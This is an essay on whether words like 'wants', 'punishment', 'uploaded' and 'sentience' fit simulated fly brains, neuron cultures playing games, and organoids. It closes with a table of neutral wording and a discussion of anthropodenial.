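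Daniel Dennett replied to Max Bennett and Peter Hacker at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 2005. He agreed that explaining what a person does differs from explaining what the person's parts do, and noted that he had drawn this distinction himself in 1969. But he denied that neuroscientists are confused when they speak of a brain region's "beliefs". In his view, they mean something much thinner than ordinary belief, and this use is legitimate if it helps them predict and explain.

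When we take what Dennett called the intentional stance, we assume that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on them. We can predict a chess computer's next move quite well by assuming that it wants to win, but nobody can predict it by following the computer's circuits. In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer complains that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to an opponent, even though no line of the program contains that instruction.

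Bennett and Hacker anticipated this defence, arguing that neuroscientists who claim to use a word in a special sense then draw conclusions that follow only from its ordinary sense. This is a real risk with emulations, since a reader who accepts that a model "wants" food in Dennett's thin sense may soon wonder whether it suffers without food. Still, Dennett's standard has the advantage that a mental description can fail it, and mental descriptions of the best-known emulated fly of September 2026 apparently do.

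### The fly that plays Doom

Three days after the MaleCNS connectome came out, software engineer Alex Wormuth announced Doomfly, a project to train a simulated fly brain to play the 1993 shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the program turns the brightness of each frame into input for 3,335 light-sensitive cells and its colours into input for 811 others. Activity then spreads through about 166,700 model neurons, and the program translates the result into turning, moving forward or shooting.

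In Wormuth's project, "punishment" means that the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of a type called PPL101 when the game character gets hurt. According to PlayGround.ru, this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections leading to MBON11, an output neuron of the fly's learning centre.

The word "punishment" has some basis in biology. In living flies, neurons of this type respond to electric shocks, and if an experimenter switches them on while a fly smells an odour, the fly later avoids that odour. But the word describes the signal's role in the model only if the model learns from it. Wormuth warns that there is no evidence yet that the model is learning to survive longer, and PlayGround.ru adds that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning, the kind of learning that Minnick and colleagues' damped network showed.

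PC Gamer, which Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) quotes, looked in on round 6,385 and found the fly "not very good". Someone who took Dennett's stance and assumed that the fly wanted to survive would have expected it to last longer by then. The assumption predicts nothing that the description of inputs, connections and controls doesn't predict better. (The fly might want to survive and be hopeless at learning how, but then the wanting would need some other evidence.)

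News reports disagree about what the dopamine signal was for. Wormuth's post, which Gizmodo quotes, says that damage triggers it "as reinforcement". Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that killing an enemy triggers the fly's dopamine receptor and encourages it to kill again. Dawn.fi's *Banaanikärpäsen aivot opetettiin pelaamaan Doomia* (2026) also describes a reward for hurting enemies. Wormuth may have changed the code, or reporters may have assumed that dopamine means reward, as it often does in popular writing. Flies have separate groups of dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, so the word "dopamine" alone doesn't show which one the signal was meant to represent.

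Wormuth's claims are more careful than much of the coverage of him. He told the New York Times that the fly had managed to kill an enemy, but he didn't think it had learned that it needed to do this. Asked about consciousness, he said, "I don't believe that's happening."

Wormuth's next project, Stonkfly, gave a model fly $100 to trade in bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that a profit activates fifteen reward neurons and a loss activates two neurons for unpleasant stimuli. After a day the fly was one dollar ahead. Anyone who had put $100 into bitcoin and done nothing would also have made a dollar on any day the price rose by 1%, so the gain alone doesn't show that the fly traded successfully. To show that the fly was trading on what its simulated eyes received, Wormuth would have to compare it with a version that was shown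 a scrambled price chart.

Other developers' simulated flies raise the same question. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) discusses a connectome that somebody set to play Pong, and corrects the title by noting that no real fly was involved. Another developer, Mark Unthank, got a simulated fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts. He programmed it to signal before turning because so few human drivers do, so its signalling doesn't show that the fly is considerate.

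### What "a real uploaded animal" claims

Michael Andregg's description of Eon Systems' fly as "a real uploaded animal" makes a much stronger claim than any of these. "Uploaded" suggests that a computer now holds what made one particular fly the animal it was. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, that requires at least rung 5, a model closer to one individual's brain than to any other. Eon had one fly's wiring but nothing the fly had learned, and its brain model is hard to place even on rung 3 because it has no activity without input.

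Researchers joked about this before anyone claimed it. When researchers finished the connectome of a female fly, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung remarked that the animal had died for the project but "could live forever in simulation". Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* quotes him as calling this a joke for science fiction enthusiasts. By the time of Eon's video, Tangermann reported a similar idea as news, beneath the line "The machine is becoming the ghost," in *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

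Kenneth Hayworth, the Eon adviser who had urged the company not to claim an upload, objected publicly. He believes that uploading is possible and expects that scientists will one day truthfully say they have uploaded a fruit fly. Mindplex reports that he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory". If people already use "uploaded" for a model that can't learn, they will have trouble explaining what is new about one that remembers what the original fly learned. Mineault also says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

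A less obvious example is in Andregg's explanation of how Eon connected the brain to the body. He said that the team knows what the brain does "when it wants to move in certain ways". For a living fly, this is harmless shorthand for activity in certain descending neurons before a movement, although Bennett and Hacker would insist that the fly, not its brain, wants to move. Describing the model this way attributes to it a motive that only the living animal has.

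### The cat, the dish and the organoid

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, more of each than a cat's cortex has. The team modelled each neuron as a simple point and based the wiring on general measurements from cat visual cortex, since nobody had mapped every connection in a cat's brain. News reports soon described a simulated cat brain.

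Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call the announcement a hoax. He said that the model neurons lacked the branches and ion channels of real ones, and that the simulation didn't come close to even an ant's brain. Markram had a stake in the matter because his own project was building much more detailed neurons. "Hoax" was too strong, since the team had counted its neurons correctly. But he was right that a neuron count doesn't show whether the network works like a cat's brain, and people who read "cat-scale" are likely to think of a cat.

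In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, started a dispute about a stronger word, "sentience", when they published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. Their system, DishBrain, connected living neurons in a dish to a simplified version of Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable stimulus after a hit and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play.

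Kagan and colleagues' paper defined sentience as "responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". In 2023, Fuat Balci and many other neuroscientists objected that the results did not justify the paper's talk of sentience and intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had stated their definition, and called for researchers to agree on terms.

Balci and colleagues have the stronger argument. A thermostat that learned how quickly a room warms up would respond to its sensor through an adaptive internal process, so it would be sentient by that definition. Researchers can define a word however they like, but most people who see "sentience" in a title will take it to mean feeling. The sentence "The neurons' rallies grew longer when misses brought unpredictable stimulation" reports the same discovery without giving anyone reason to object.

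Cortical Labs later connected neurons to Doom. In PCGamesN's *Scientists get Doom running on chips powered by 200,000 human neurons*, Kagan says the neurons can "find enemies and shoot". A decoder turns the neurons' activity into game commands. According to *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026), Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, warned in the project's notes that the decoder tended to start learning to play by itself. He had included settings that replaced the neurons' signal with noise or silence.

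Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times*, tested these settings in software, without living cells. In the main set of 451 runs, the player passed a modest score in 27% of runs with the normal signal, 7% with noise and 8% with silence. It never killed anything. Buntz concludes that the decoder did not account for all of the player's performance. That seems right, but the signal also carried information about the game, so a plain wire passing on that information might have beaten noise as well. Crediting the neurons with finding enemies would require evidence that living cells do better than the wire.

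In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported another kind of resemblance in *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network Development*. They grew pea-sized organoids from human stem cells for about ten months and recorded increasingly complex rhythms. They trained a computer program to estimate the age of premature babies from features of their brain recordings, such as the gaps between bursts of activity. When they gave the program recordings from organoids, its estimates rose broadly in line with the organoids' ages.

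This is good evidence that some features of early brain activity develop on a similar timetable in organoids and babies, even though organoids get no signals from a body. Headlines about baby-like brain waves suggested more than that, but the program compared only a few features, and recordings from a baby's scalp combine the activity of large areas of cortex, which an organoid lacks. Trujillo and colleagues said they weren't claiming that an organoid works like a newborn's cortex. As with slow waves in a dish, young cortical tissue readily produces bursts and pauses, so their resemblance to a baby's is little evidence that an organoid has a baby's experiences.

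### Choosing the word

Without any mental words, research on emulations would be nearly unreadable. Writers can avoid most of the problems these words cause by asking what researchers observed and what further test would justify using the word.

| Word | What people usually observed | What would justify it as a description of function | Neutral wording until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps | Slow waves, or very little activity | It passes the tests that biologists use for animals, with no timer in the software | "The network alternates between firing and silence" |
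| Remembers | Activity or a changed connection that outlasts a stimulus | Later behaviour depends on which stimulus it was, and undoing the change removes the effect | "Activity continued after the odour stopped" |
| Wants | Movement towards something, such as food | It finds a new route when the old one is blocked, and an internal need changes how hard it tries | "Sugar input increased forward movement" |
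| Feels pain | Withdrawal, or an input labelled "punishment" | It learns from harm, protects an injury and weighs harm against its needs, which would justify "responds to harm as an animal does" | "The damage signal changed connections to MBON11" |
| Thinks | Complicated activity, or success in a game | An internal state stands for something it isn't sensing, and altering that state alters its behaviour to match | "The program turned the network's activity into game controls" |

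Unlike the other terms, "feels pain" would not be fully justified by passing the tests, because whether the system felt anything would still depend on which theory of consciousness is right. "Remembers" is much easier to justify, and a trained version of Minnick and colleagues' damped network could probably qualify already.

The writer should also say which part of the system produced the behavior. *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, the web page for a simulator, explains that spikes spread through the fly's real wiring but that the rhythm of the legs is hand-written. The page also invites visitors to fire the fly's "real neurons", which is an exaggeration because the neurons are simulated. A writer can safely use a phrase like "punishment signal" after explaining what the signal does to the model.

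### When avoiding mental words is the mistake

Neutral wording can mislead too. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to accept that humans and other animals share a trait when they may well share it. He argued that when a chimpanzee and a person behave alike after a fight, the simplest explanation is often that similar mental processes are involved, because the two species inherited so much from a common ancestor. Calling a chimpanzee's kiss "mouth-to-mouth contact" sounds more scientific, but it implies that the similarity to a human kiss is superficial.

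Doctors once made a similar mistake about newborn babies. Until the 1980s, many operated on them with little or no pain relief, partly because they took the babies' responses for mere reflexes. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies given the strong painkiller fentanyl during heart surgery had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications than those not given it. Calling the responses reflexes was a claim about the babies, even though it sounded cautious, and doctors had acted on it with too little evidence.

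De Waal's argument doesn't apply directly to emulations, because a model fly has no ancestors. The argument has some force if the model behaves like the animal because of mechanisms copied from it, and very little if the behaviour comes from a hand-written rule or a trained controller.

Nevertheless, the virtual flies can't be dismissed as mere maps, because Wormuth's program runs a network built from the connectome. Qubit assures its readers that no conscious being suffers in these projects because a connectome is a map, not a live recording of a working brain. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* compares it to a metro map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is travelling or how they feel. That is a good reason not to worry about a connectome stored on a disk, but it doesn't apply to a running network. The better reasons for doubt are that the model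 leaves out most of what a fly's neurons do and has not passed even a basic test of learning.

People can take the possibility of sentience seriously without describing the flies as tortured. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and wants the experiments to continue, but he suggests that people start practising some respect now, before anyone emulates a cat or a human baby. Researchers will also need mental words to see when a case deserves more care. If a future model kept its weight off an injured leg and its makers recorded only "a persistent asymmetry in leg forces", few readers would recognise the kind of behaviour that Birch wants research teams to publish immediately.
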